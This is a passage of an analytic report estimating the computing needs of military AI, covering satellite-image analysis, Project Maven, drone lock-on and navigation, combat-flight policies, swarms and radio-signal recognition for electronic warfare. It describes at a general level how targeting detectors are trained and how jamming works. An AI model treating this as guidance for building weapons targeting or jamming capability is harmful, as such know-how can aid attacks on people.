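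The error kept falling slowly as the number of images grew, in proportion to N^−0.03, where N is the number of images. Ten times as many images reduce the error by about 7%, and 200 times as many by about 15%. Model size made no measurable difference, and the training curves of the four models nearly coincide.

Both results are weaker than they look. The MITRE group trained on six sizes of dataset, but about half of the runs stopped improving early. The curve fits the three good runs closely (R² of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit) but fits all six badly (0.18), so the trend is suggestive at best. In the comparison of model sizes, every model got the same amount of training, but a large model usually needs more than a small one before its advantage shows. Wickrema and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend repeating the comparison with training scaled to the size of the model. Still, their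 result agrees with what the NASA group saw with two million images, and with the small gain that Inkawhich got from a larger general network on radar images.

Each of MITRE's data-scaling runs used only eight H100s from its Federal AI Sandbox cluster, and a search for stable training settings used 32. The group also tried larger batches, in which the model processes more images before each adjustment. Larger batches are the usual way to spread a run over more chips, but they did not speed up learning in the early and middle stages of training. Assuming a run on eight H100s lasted a month at 40% utilization, it would have used 8×10^21 FLOP, or about a 60,000th of Grok 4's training compute.

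What does it mean for compute denial if data is the limit? A developer in this position runs out of useful new images before running out of chips, so withholding chips would do little to make the model worse. Withholding images might do more, at least against a country without its own imaging satellites. Some computing is still necessary to go through a larger archive. One pass of the 1.8-billion-parameter model over all 10^15 pixels, at 256 pixels per patch, takes

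6 × 1.8 billion × (10^15 / 256) ≈ 4×10^22 FLOP

or about 1,200 H100-days. Ten passes would occupy a hundred H100s for four months. That is more than a university department has, and MITRE itself had not finished labelling its full dataset because of limited computing. But it is about a thousandth of Grok 4's run, and a government that wanted such a model could easily find the chips.

This argument applies to encoders, the kind of model the MITRE group trained. An encoder turns an image into a set of numbers that another program can use, for instance to draw boxes around aircraft. A vision-language model joins an encoder to a language model, so that an analyst can ask whether the fuel trucks at an airfield fit the pattern of last year's exercise. Answering that takes background knowledge and reasoning, which come largely from the language model, and training a good language model takes far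 more computing than training an encoder. Wickrema and colleagues measured how well their models filled in missing pixels. They did not test reasoning, or whether lower error leads to better detection, which they leave for later work. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a country short of chips would fall behind in models that reason over images.

### All the land on Earth, once a day

For running a finished model, a useful extreme case is to image all land every day at a resolution of 0.5 meters and search every pixel. The inputs, all of them assumptions that a reader can change, are:

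- land area: 149 million square kilometers, or 1.49×10^14 square meters
- pixels: each covers 0.25 square meters, which makes 6×10^14 a day
- detector: 2×10^5 FLOP per pixel
- one H100 at 40% utilization: 3.5×10^19 FLOP a day

YOLOv8-large, the detector trained on the *Zhousidun* pictures, takes 4×10^5 FLOP per pixel at 640 by 640 pixels. The detector figure is about half that, as is the figure for the next smaller version of YOLOv8.

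The day's work is 6×10^14 × 2×10^5 = 1.2×10^20 FLOP, which takes 3.5 H100s, so four chips would be enough for the entire planet. No known satellite fleet collects that much imagery at this resolution, and clouds would hide much of it anyway. MITRE's whole dataset, most of it collected over five years, contains less than two days' worth of such pixels.

The same figures give some idea of how a detector compares with Maxar's hypothetical analyst. If the company's satellites cover four million square kilometers a day at 0.5 meters, one H100 would search a day's images in a little over two hours. (The analyst would notice a great many things that the detector has no training to find.)

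A vision transformer of 7 billion parameters, about the size of Meta's largest DINOv3, would take roughly 270 times as much computing per pixel as the detector. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the day's images contain 2.3×10^12 patches, and processing each patch takes 2 × 7 billion = 1.4×10^10 FLOP. The total is 3.3×10^22 FLOP a day, which would require about 950 H100s.

Sharpening the images to 0.3 meters would multiply the pixels by 2.8, and taking images hourly would multiply them by 24. Comparing each new image with an older one to find changes doubles the computing unless the system has stored its analysis of the older image. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the American government, asked companies in July 2026 for AI that can detect changes worldwide to support its basic geographic data, according to *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered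 Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions* (Vance, 2026).

A small detector could also easily reduce the computing needed, because most of the land surface is forest, desert, ice and farmland where nothing of military interest happens on a given day. If the detector searched everything and passed only the most interesting 1% of the area to the large model, that model would need about ten H100s, and the whole system fewer than 15. But the large model would never receive anything the detector missed, so camouflage would only need to work against the detector.

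### Ten thousand video feeds

Video produces far more pixels than satellite imagery. Suppose 10,000 drones and fixed cameras send live video around the clock, at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 30 frames a second. Each feed produces 62 million pixels a second, so together they produce 5.4×10^16 pixels a day, 90 times as many as the daily satellite image of all land.

At 2×10^5 FLOP per pixel, a detector processing 6.2×10^11 pixels per second needs 1.2×10^17 FLOP/s. That would take about 310 H100s running at 4×10^14 FLOP/s each. A truck hardly moves in a thirtieth of a second, so the detector could check five frames a second instead of 30, which would reduce the number of H100s to 52.

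A vision-language model could instead describe what is happening in each feed and answer questions about it. A model with 70 billion parameters that processes 1,000 tokens a second per feed needs 2 × 70 billion × 1,000 = 1.4×10^14 FLOP/s for each one. Running it on 10,000 feeds would take 3,500 H100s.

| Job | FLOP per day | H100s at 40% utilization | H100s at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All land daily, detector | 1.2×10^20 | 4 | 14 |
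| All land daily, 7-billion-parameter model | 3.3×10^22 | 950 | 3,800 |
| 10,000 feeds, detector | 1.1×10^22 | 310 | 1,240 |
| 10,000 feeds, 70-billion-parameter model | 1.2×10^23 | 3,500 | 14,000 |

Running both large-model jobs would take about 4,450 H100s at 40% utilization. At $50,000 each, including the data center, the chips would cost about $220 million. Even at 10% utilization, the two jobs would need only about 1% of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

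These numbers depend most on the assumption of 1,000 tokens a second. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, that covers one frame a second, shrunk to about 675 by 380 pixels. At that size, a person on foot seen from high altitude may disappear. Reading every frame at full resolution would take 243,000 tokens a second per feed and about 850,000 H100s in total, nearly half of what OpenAI had in use. Image analysis could therefore in principle require as much computing as a frontier lab has, but only if an armed force used the most compute-intensive model on every pixel of every frame. There is no good reason to do that when a detector can pick out the moments worth examining.

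Ten thousand feeds is a high figure for peacetime. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 live data feeds of all kinds in its main system in 2024. A large war fought with small drones could put many more cameras in the air, and the computing needed would grow in proportion.

The kind of chip matters less here than in training a frontier model, because chips can process each image or feed separately. A detector fits on almost any GPU. The 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, and an H100 has 80, so each copy needs at least two H100s with a fast link between them. Storing the parameters with fewer bits reduces the memory needed, but usually makes the model's output somewhat worse.

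### Project Maven

The Pentagon has been doing this since 2017, when Work started Project Maven to apply machine learning to the Predator video that nobody had time to watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The name Maven now covers both a set of computer vision models that find objects in images and video, and Palantir's software, Maven Smart System. NGA took over the models in January 2023, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Maven Smart System shows the models' detections on a map with other intelligence, suggests which aircraft or missile could strike a target, and passes on the order.

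Use of Maven has grown quickly. Central Command alone had about 13,000 accounts in August 2024, though only some 2,500 people logged in several times a week. By May 2025 the vision side had 20,000 active users across the armed forces. CSIS inferred roughly 80,000 users in 2026 from Palantir's statement that Maven Smart System's user base doubles every six months. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using the software matched the targeting performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

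In March 2026 a memo from the deputy defense secretary gave Maven Smart System stable funding as a "program of record" and put the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office in charge of it. Every combatant command was already using the software by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related program for coordinating strikes. By September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

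The computing needed for image analysis grows with the number of images and the number of models run on each. Adding users doesn't necessarily add much, because once a model has found a launcher, the system can show it to 80,000 people with little more computing than showing it to one. But Maven lets its users build their own models, so the number of models tends to grow with the number of users.

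### NGA's shortage of computing

In August 2024 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the director of NGA, said that this growth was straining the agency. He said that with many more detections and models but "the same level of compute that you had in 2017", everything starts to slow down, and that he already saw evidence of it.

Whitworth's remark is compatible with the estimate above that a handful of chips can search the planet. He was describing an old stock of chips facing a larger job, and he gave little indication of how large that job is. For example, suppose a program began in 2017 with ten V100s. If the volume of images tripled and the number of models grew tenfold, the load would be 30 times as large, and the program would need 300 V100s, or fewer than 40 H100s. Whitworth called the shortage "a potential resource issue", and his other complaints were about having too few people to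 label data and the difficulty of sending large image files.

A real system also needs far more computing than the minimum. If an agency runs 20 separate detectors over every image, reaches 10% utilization instead of 40%, and keeps three times the capacity it needs on average to handle busy hours, the daily search of all land takes 840 H100s (3.5 × 20 × 4 × 3) instead of four. Maven needs additional capacity because it runs on three networks with different levels of classification, which can't easily share chips.

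Running new models over old images can add to the computing needed. Whitworth said in a May 2025 speech (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*) that NGA stores more than 290 petabytes in Amazon's cloud. If all of this were imagery at one byte per pixel, running a new detector over it would take about 1,700 H100-days. A 7-billion-parameter model would take about 460,000 H100-days, or 15 months on a thousand H100s. An agency could avoid most of that by searching only the relevant places and dates.

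The shortage was still a concern in 2025. Albon (2025) reported in *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025* that in March Whitworth named money for computing power as one of NGA's biggest needs and warned that data processing could begin to lag without it. By May the agency was the largest user of H100s in the parts of Amazon's cloud reserved for classified work. Whitworth also said that the delay in running Maven's models had fallen by 80% in about a year. Better software may account for some of the improvement. He still expected further computing problems as more satellites went up.

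A new director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, continued the requests in 2026. The *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* (2026), given to a House subcommittee in April, asks for money for storage and computing and predicts that the data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal 2032. In May the agency's deputy director said demand for its support had risen sharply over the past year, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026).

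None of these officials gave a chip count, so their accounts can't confirm the estimates directly. They do support the claim that the pressure on computing comes from inference rather than training, since Whitworth spoke each time about running models. Directors asking for a larger budget also have a reason to stress what they lack. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, argues in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that the technology is mature and that the main obstacles are scarce labelled data, classification rules that keep developers from seeing the images they need, approval procedures that prevent changes to a model once it is in service, and analysts who prefer to check everything by eye. The agency may also be short of chips, but buying more would not solve these problems.

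The volume of data is predicted to grow much more slowly than the supply of computing. If it triples in six years, it grows by about 20% a year, while the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year by Emberson's estimate. A force that kept using detectors of today's size would therefore need a smaller share of that stock each year. Switching to larger models would increase the computing needed far more than the growth in data, since moving from the mid-size detector to the 7-billion-parameter model raises the computing per pixel about 270-fold at once. NGA had at least three tests of models that combine images and text under way in May 2025, and Whitworth expected them to make identifying targets faster and more complete.

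## Autonomy for drones and combat aircraft

Software in a data center can use as many chips as its owner can pay for, whereas a drone has to carry its computer, and an attack drone destroys it on the first successful flight. Armed forces put computers on board anyway, because jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot, often just as the drone nears its target. People call the result autonomy, a word that covers four quite different abilities:

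- lock-on: the pilot picks a target and the drone flies the last stretch by itself
- navigation without satellites: the drone works out where it is when GPS fails
- combat flight: the aircraft maneuvers against an opponent who is maneuvering too
- group coordination: several drones divide targets and routes among themselves

A drone sold as autonomous may have only lock-on, so each ability needs its own estimate.

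### Lock-on

Kateryna Bondar describes several Ukrainian lock-on systems in CSIS's March 2025 study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Most are used on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers by live video. With the widely used VGI-9 system, the pilot finds a truck or tank on the screen and switches on the lock. The software then finds the same object in each frame and steers toward it, even if the radio link drops. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline.

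Much of Ukraine's image recognition relies on YOLOv8, the open-source family of detectors that Gupta's group trained on pictures of destroyers, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*, which retells an investigation by the Kyiv Independent. The small version of YOLOv8 takes about 29 billion FLOP per image. Fine-tuning it with 100 passes through 100,000 labelled pictures takes

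29 billion × 3 × 100,000 × 100 ≈ 9×10^17 FLOP

or 36 minutes on one H100. On board, checking 30 frames a second takes about 9×10^11 FLOP/s, roughly a thousandth of an H100's 16-bit peak.

Ukrainian developers keep their models and datasets small on purpose. The defense ministry has a large labelled collection of combat footage, and a drone maker can ask for only the part that matches its camera and flying height. The ministry's team found that several small specialized models analysed drone video more accurately than a single large one. Small models are also quick to retrain when the enemy changes its camouflage, and collecting new examples probably takes longer than the training. The team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles, needs about a week to record enough of a new weapon's sound.

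### How well it has worked in Ukraine

CSIS reports that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and several people from different organizations agreed on these figures. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a trial comparing similar missions with and without the software, especially since some of the people interviewed sell it. Operators also told Bondar that highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30–50% of the time without the software, so it would only roughly double their success rate.

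The Kyiv Independent found a similar improvement, from 20% to 80%, in preliminary data from one brigade that used The Fourth Law's modules. But Bondar had also interviewed the company's founder, so the two reports may be based partly on the same experience.

*Russian Sparta Unit Used 100 Lancet UAVs, Hitting Only Three Targets* (Safronov, 2026) reports a much worse result. The Lancet is a Russian attack drone that has had a form of lock-on since 2023. One unit's 3% hit rate can't be generalized to all Lancets, and a drone can miss for reasons unrelated to its software, but the result shows how much hit rates can vary between units and places.

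In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested lock-on for almost two years called the technology "raw". The drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras couldn't recognize targets 500 meters away. Bondar, however, puts the average recognition range in combat at one kilometer. Both armies were instead buying drones controlled through a trailing fiber-optic cable, which jammers can't block.

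These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Lock-on could therefore have worked as well as Bondar's interviewees said even if only about one drone in 200 had it.

The technology has since spread. By July 2026 Germany had reportedly paid €90 million for 50,000 FPV drones with targeting software from the American company Auterion, and Ukraine had received some of them (Chiu, 2026, *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine*). That order is five times the size of the 2024 purchase. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported in October that dozens of Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's own drone, whose computer takes over for the last 500 meters after a human has chosen the target.

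The war has also turned somewhat in Ukraine's favor, though not because of AI alone. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) attributes Ukraine's advantage in drones and its counterattacks to better planning, strikes on Russian air defenses and new weapons. One of the new weapons is the Hornet, an attack drone with a 150-kilometer range from Swift Beat, former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) calls the company, now named Perennial Autonomy, a key player in the use of AI at the front.

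Drones that choose their own targets are much rarer. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a September 2026 report from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, concluded that AI still could not fully replace the operator. Russia may have gone further. In October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian drone that selects its own targets, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. Bondar concludes in later research that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat, and she discusses this claim on The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*.

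### Navigation without satellites

A long-range drone can find its way by comparing what its camera sees with satellite images and terrain data loaded before takeoff. Ukraine's drones need this method to cross a jammed strip 60 kilometers wide along the border and then follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints around Russian air defenses.

The map itself takes little storage. A corridor 1,000 kilometers long and 10 kilometers wide has an area of 10 billion square meters. At one pixel per square meter and one byte per pixel, its image takes up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

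Suppose a developer trains a network to match camera pictures with map pictures, using ten million pairs, ten passes through the data and 50 billion FLOP per pair. Training takes 50 billion × 3 × 10 million × 10 = 1.5×10^19 FLOP, or about ten hours on an H100. Matching five pairs a second in flight takes 2.5×10^11 FLOP/s. Some systems need less because they track how the ground moves beneath the camera and calculate the drone's motion with ordinary geometry. The American company Skydio used improved geometric methods and a large amount of its own flight data to raise the maximum altitude for this kind of navigation from 30 to 300 meters. An armed force still needs recent pictures of the enemy's territory, which requires satellites.

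### Combat flight

In a race or a dogfight, the software has to react within a fraction of a second to situations that no programmer listed in advance. Developers therefore train it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with rewards for passing a gate or getting behind an opponent. After millions or billions of training steps, they load the finished network, called a policy, onto a real aircraft.

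*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., *Nature*, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its policy trained for 100 million steps in 50 minutes on one RTX 3090, a gaming card. At 40% of an assumed peak of 71 trillion FLOP/s, the card would have performed 8.5×10^16 FLOP in that time. The real figure was probably far lower, because a policy of about 21,000 parameters is too small to use that much of the card's capacity. If training used every step ten times, the policy itself required 6 × 21,000 × 100 million × 10, or about 10^14 FLOP.

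Later projects set harder tasks. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a policy that races from camera images and runs entirely on the drone. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) covers policies for racetracks the drone has never seen. The expert policy in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps teach human racing pilots, and the one in *HyperDrone* (2026) turns a drone to face a target in its camera view. The table converts each training time into an amount of computing, assuming the hardware ran at 40% of its peak speed.

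| Policy | Hardware and time | Assumed peak, trillion FLOP/s | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | RTX 3090, 50 minutes | 71 | 8.5×10^16 |
| *SkyDreamer* | about half an A100, 50 hours | 162 | 1.2×10^19 |
| *Bridging Performance and Generalization*, camera version | RTX 2080 Ti, 18 hours | 54 | 1.4×10^18 |
| *AI Coaching*, expert | RTX 5080, 8 hours | 113 | 1.3×10^18 |
| *HyperDrone* | RTX 5090, 4 hours | 210 | 1.2×10^18 |

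These are upper estimates. The *HyperDrone* policy also trains on an RTX 3060 in 15 hours, less than four times as long as on the faster card, although the RTX 3060's rated speed is about eight times lower. This suggests that training doesn't use the faster card's full capacity. Grok 4's training run used about 40 million times as much computing as the *SkyDreamer* run, the largest in the table.

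Very fast simulators help keep the totals low. *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported collecting up to 25,000 simulation steps a second. *Learning to Fly in Seconds* (2023) reported 1.28 billion steps a second on a laptop's graphics chip, though without camera images. It also reported a policy that learned basic flight control in 18 seconds on a 2020 MacBook Pro.

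Air combat probably takes more computing. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held simulated dogfights called the AlphaDogfight Trials. Software from Heron Systems, a small American company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nothing. The company cited four billion simulations and at least 12 years of flying experience. Those figures agree if each "simulation" was one decision and the software made ten decisions a second, which would add up to 12.7 years.

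Four billion steps would take about 3.4×10^18 FLOP if each used as much computation as a Swift step, or about 3×10^21 FLOP (80 H100-days) if each used as much as a step of the *SkyDreamer* policy. The lower figure is more plausible for the trials, because the software received the opponent's exact position from the simulator and had no images to interpret.

DARPA then moved to real aircraft. In September 2023 its software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against an F-16 flown by a human, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A throughout. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Even if they had retrained the policy from scratch before every flight, using 3×10^21 FLOP each time, the total would be about 6×10^22 FLOP, or 1/8,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

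That work is also out of date. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let AI fly a Gripen E fighter in mock combat at ranges where the pilots can't see each other. A fight at that distance depends on radar, jamming and missiles. The simulator has to model all three, so, like simulated radar images, it depends on intelligence about the enemy's equipment.

### Group coordination

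Dividing targets among drones takes little computing. A standard algorithm for assigning 50 drones to 50 targets takes on the order of 50³, or 125,000, operations, which even a cheap phone finishes in moments. Drones have more difficulty agreeing on what they have seen when jamming blocks their messages, and adapting when half of them are lost.

If a group of drones learns to coordinate by reinforcement learning, a generous estimate of the training compute is the *SkyDreamer* run's 1.2×10^19 FLOP multiplied by 20 for the number of drones and by 10 for longer training, which gives 2.4×10^21 FLOP. Coordination needs little onboard computing compared with image recognition, unless a language model directs the group.

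CSIS found only small experiments with such groups in early 2025. That May, Ukrainian observers saw Russia testing groups of two to six drones that reportedly recognized one another by the color of their wings. The drones carried Nvidia Jetson modules, small computers that sanctions were meant to keep out of Russia. *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 Ukraine was combining air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming to retake territory.

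### A national program

The next table uses the same kind of multiplication as the one for target recognition. Development is assumed to take 20 times the compute of the final run, and the numbers of models and training runs are guesses.

| Ability | FLOP per training run | Models × runs a year | H100s in constant use, at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-on | 9×10^17 | 100 × 52 | 7 |
| Navigation | 1.5×10^19 | 20 × 4 | 2 |
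| Combat flight | 3×10^21 | 10 × 4 | 190 |
| Group coordination | 2.4×10^21 | 10 × 4 | 150 |

The total is about 350 H100s, which would cost about $17 million at $50,000 each. At 10% utilization, the total would be 1,400, still less than a thousandth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Lock-on, the only one of the four that Ukraine has clearly bought in quantity, accounts for a fiftieth of the total, even with weekly retraining.

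The Institute for the Study of War mentions reports that Ukraine is short of computing power, which seems odd given these numbers. The shortage may come from other work. Ukraine's defense ministry, for instance, uses automatic analysis of recorded drone video only for the most difficult footage because the analysis takes so much computing power.

### What a drone can carry

A 10-inch FPV drone that empties a 180 watt-hour battery in 15 minutes uses 720 watts on average. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so running one at full power would roughly halve the flight time even if the chip and its cooling weighed nothing. A Jetson Orin NX, the module that runs the *SkyDreamer* policy, draws up to about 25 watts, which the battery can easily supply. But nearly all of that power becomes heat inside a small casing, and the chip slows down if it gets too hot.

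A module light enough for a drone to carry can still be too expensive. DroneXL reports that The Fourth Law's module costs about $70, or 10–20% of a drone's cost, which implies a drone costing $350 to $700. An Orin NX costs several hundred dollars and could double the cost of such a drone. The German-financed drones cost €1,800 each, so their makers can spend more on a module.

Memory speed limits the size of the model a drone can run. OpenVLA, a general robot-control model from 2024, has 7 billion parameters and produces seven tokens for each movement. Stored at 8 bits per parameter, it takes 7 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it for every token. An Orin NX reads about 100 gigabytes a second, enough for 14 tokens, or two movements, per second. A drone flying at 30 meters a second would travel 15 meters between corrections.

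Simple control policies can be tiny. The one in *Learning to Seek* (2019) steered a palm-sized drone toward a light while running on a microcontroller with 12.5 kilobytes of free memory, enough for about 3,000 numbers at 32 bits each.

The drone's battery and memory speed limit the size of the model it can run, however large the data center that trains it. A larger data center can train the same small model for longer, but longer training eventually stops helping. The general racing policy in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* didn't get significantly better at unfamiliar tracks after 500 million training steps, and the light-seeking policy got worse when trained for too long.

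An armed force can get around the onboard limit in some cases. A drone connected by fiber-optic cable can use a computer on the ground to run the model, so the computer is not destroyed in the attack. An uncrewed combat aircraft the size of a small jet can power and cool hardware that draws far more than 25 watts, so the case for large onboard models is much stronger for such an aircraft than for an FPV drone.

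### The case for much larger needs

Self-driving cars provide the strongest evidence that these estimates are too low. In mid-2025 Tesla reported a training cluster in Texas equivalent to 67,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, that cluster can perform about 8×10^26 FLOP a year, more than Grok 4's training run used. The trained model runs on a computer in the car that draws on the order of 100 watts. So a very large data center can improve a model that has to fit on a modest chip, at least when the developer has enough driving data.

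Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, told NPR that its software is very different from the AI in a Tesla. Andriy Chulyk of Sine Engineering, another Ukrainian firm, concluded from Tesla's long struggle with full autonomy that it is not worth pursuing for now.

Tesla needs so much computing largely because its cars must almost never make a serious mistake. Driving in the United States causes roughly one death per 80 million miles. A cheap drone that misses one target in five is still a good weapon, so its maker has little reason to pay for the data and computing needed to remove the rarest errors.

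General robot-control models have so far used much less computing than Tesla. OpenVLA trained on 64 A100s for 14 days, or about 7×10^21 FLOP at 30% utilization. It builds on Llama 2, an open-weight language model whose own training took about 8×10^22 FLOP (6 × 7 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens). As with SARATR-X, most of the computing went into training an existing model that was free to download.

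Large models can also produce training data for small ones. The American company Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine to train targeting software, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. If a vision-language model with 70 billion parameters labelled all of it, at 1,000 tokens per second of video, the job would take

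2 × 70 billion × 1,000 × 1.8 billion seconds ≈ 2.5×10^23 FLOP

or 73 H100s for 100 days. Building a model that invents realistic video takes far more. Nvidia trained Cosmos, a family of such models that it released in 2025, on 10,000 H100s for about three months. That is around 3×10^25 FLOP, a sixteenth of Grok 4's run and about seven times the whole national program above.

Military autonomy would need as much computing as self-driving cars only if armed forces wanted drones that act correctly in rare and confusing situations with no human to check them. Such drones would have to tell soldiers from civilians, for example, a problem that Bondar told the Kyiv Independent nobody has solved. A government that insisted on solving it before letting drones choose their targets could well end up with a cluster like Tesla's, which would cost over $3 billion at $50,000 per H100 and equal about 4%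 of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025. If the government tolerated mistakes, it could field drones that choose their targets using far less computing.

The footage would also have to be good enough. Ukraine has more than two million hours of it, but much of it comes from cheap analog cameras. Finally, the armed force would have to need a model that it couldn't download. Nvidia's Cosmos and OpenVLA can both be downloaded, because their developers published the parameters.

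## Electronic warfare

Electronic warfare is the contest to use radio waves and to stop the enemy from using them. Armed forces use radio waves to find aircraft, command units and guide missiles. An electronic warfare crew listens for these signals, works out what is sending them and from where, and then tries to make the enemy's radar or radio useless, for example by jamming it.

A receiver first has to detect a signal above the background noise. Software or an analyst then identifies the source from features such as the signal's frequency and pulse length. Several receivers can locate the source by comparing the signal's direction or exact arrival time at each one. A crew that knows a radar's frequency can put all the jammer's power on it. IEEE's *Radar countermeasures* calls this spot jamming. Barrage jamming covers a wide band, so it works against a radar that keeps changing frequency,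 but it puts less power on each frequency. A jammer can also record the radar's own pulses and send back altered copies, so that the radar shows a target at the wrong distance or speed.

Machine learning can do much of the identification. A neural network can learn to recognize a type of radar by its waveform, or a radio by its modulation, the changes in strength, frequency or phase that carry information. It can also tell individual transmitters apart, because two radars of the same model have slightly different components and so send slightly different signals. A navy could use these differences to follow a particular ship.

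Choosing a response is harder. Aircraft jammers have traditionally identified the radar and then used a preprogrammed countermeasure. This can fail against a new radar, or one whose software changes its behavior. DARPA started its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures program to build jammers that generate a response to an unknown radar during flight.

### The size of signal-recognition networks

Much of the public research began with RadioML, a series of datasets of short radio signals. In *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) trained networks to distinguish 11 kinds of modulation. Each example had 128 samples, each a pair of numbers that together give the wave's strength and phase. The largest network trained for about 23 minutes on a Titan X, a gaming card. Assuming the card ran at 40% of a peak of 6.7 trillion FLOP/s, training took 3.7×10^15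 FLOP, or nine seconds on an H100. In heavy noise, methods based on hand-designed features needed signals about two to three times as strong as the network needed.

For the next dataset, O'Shea, Roy and Clancy (2017), in *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, used 24 kinds of modulation and a network with 236,344 parameters. Training on two million examples took 16 hours on one V100:

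57,600 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2.9×10^18 FLOP

Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP is about 170 million times as much. As with other small networks, the true training figure is probably lower.

Recent foundation models for radio signals are much bigger, though still tiny by frontier standards. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Radio-FM*, trained a family of models with 2.4 million to 115 million parameters. One member of the group works at China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defense electronics company. The models learned by filling in hidden parts of about 20 million signals from 15 datasets, which they went through ten times. The largest needs 26.3 billion operations for a signal of 1,024 samples. Its parameter count implies that this figure counts a multiplication and an addition together, so the training compute is:

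26.3 billion × 2 × 3 × 20.2 million × 10 ≈ 3.2×10^19 FLOP

One H100 could do this training run in 22 hours, and Grok 4's training used about 16 million times as much computing. The estimate is high because the signals average only about 590 samples and the main network skips their hidden parts.

Making the models bigger helped little when labelled examples were plentiful. After full fine-tuning, average accuracy on 15 tests was 77.5% with 17 million parameters and 77.8% with 115 million. On one of the early RadioML datasets, the largest model reached 63.3%. *A Lightweight Deep Learning Model for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) reports 61.2% on the same dataset. Its model has 26,638 parameters and took at most 2×10^14 FLOP to train. The two projects may have divided the data differently, but 2.1 percentage points is a small gap when one model used more than 100,000 times as much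 computing as the other.

One reason is that many of the signals in that dataset are too noisy for any network to recognize. The public datasets may also be too simple for a large network to have an advantage. *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification* (2022) found this with the later RadioML dataset, on which a larger network did about as well as a smaller one. Network size could matter more over a real battlefield, where signals from hundreds of transmitters overlap.

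### A response within microseconds

A radar signal travels at the speed of light, so each microsecond of delay in sending back a copied pulse makes the false target appear 150 meters farther away. A dedicated memory circuit copies the pulse without a neural network. A neural network can take several pulses to decide what the circuit should do, but those pulses may be less than a millisecond apart, and a modern radar can change its frequency or waveform between them. Devising a new countermeasure can take longer. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* puts the time available against the most advanced threats at seconds to minutes.

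For the fastest decisions, engineers often use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they can configure for one task. It sits beside the receiver and processes samples as they arrive. In *Real-Time and Embedded Deep Learning on FPGA for RF Signal Classification*, Soltani, Sagduyu and colleagues (2019) ran a small network on an FPGA to distinguish six kinds of modulation from one another and from noise. Each decision took 24 microseconds, compared with 3.6 milliseconds on the GPU of a Jetson AGX Xavier module. Accuracy was 94% on the FPGA and 95% on the GPU.

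The FLOP/s required follow from the sampling rate and the size of the network:

- samples per decision: 900, or 1,800 input numbers
- connections between the layers: 1,800 × 100 + 100 × 20 + 20 × 7 = 182,140
- work per decision: 2 × 182,140 ≈ 364,000 FLOP
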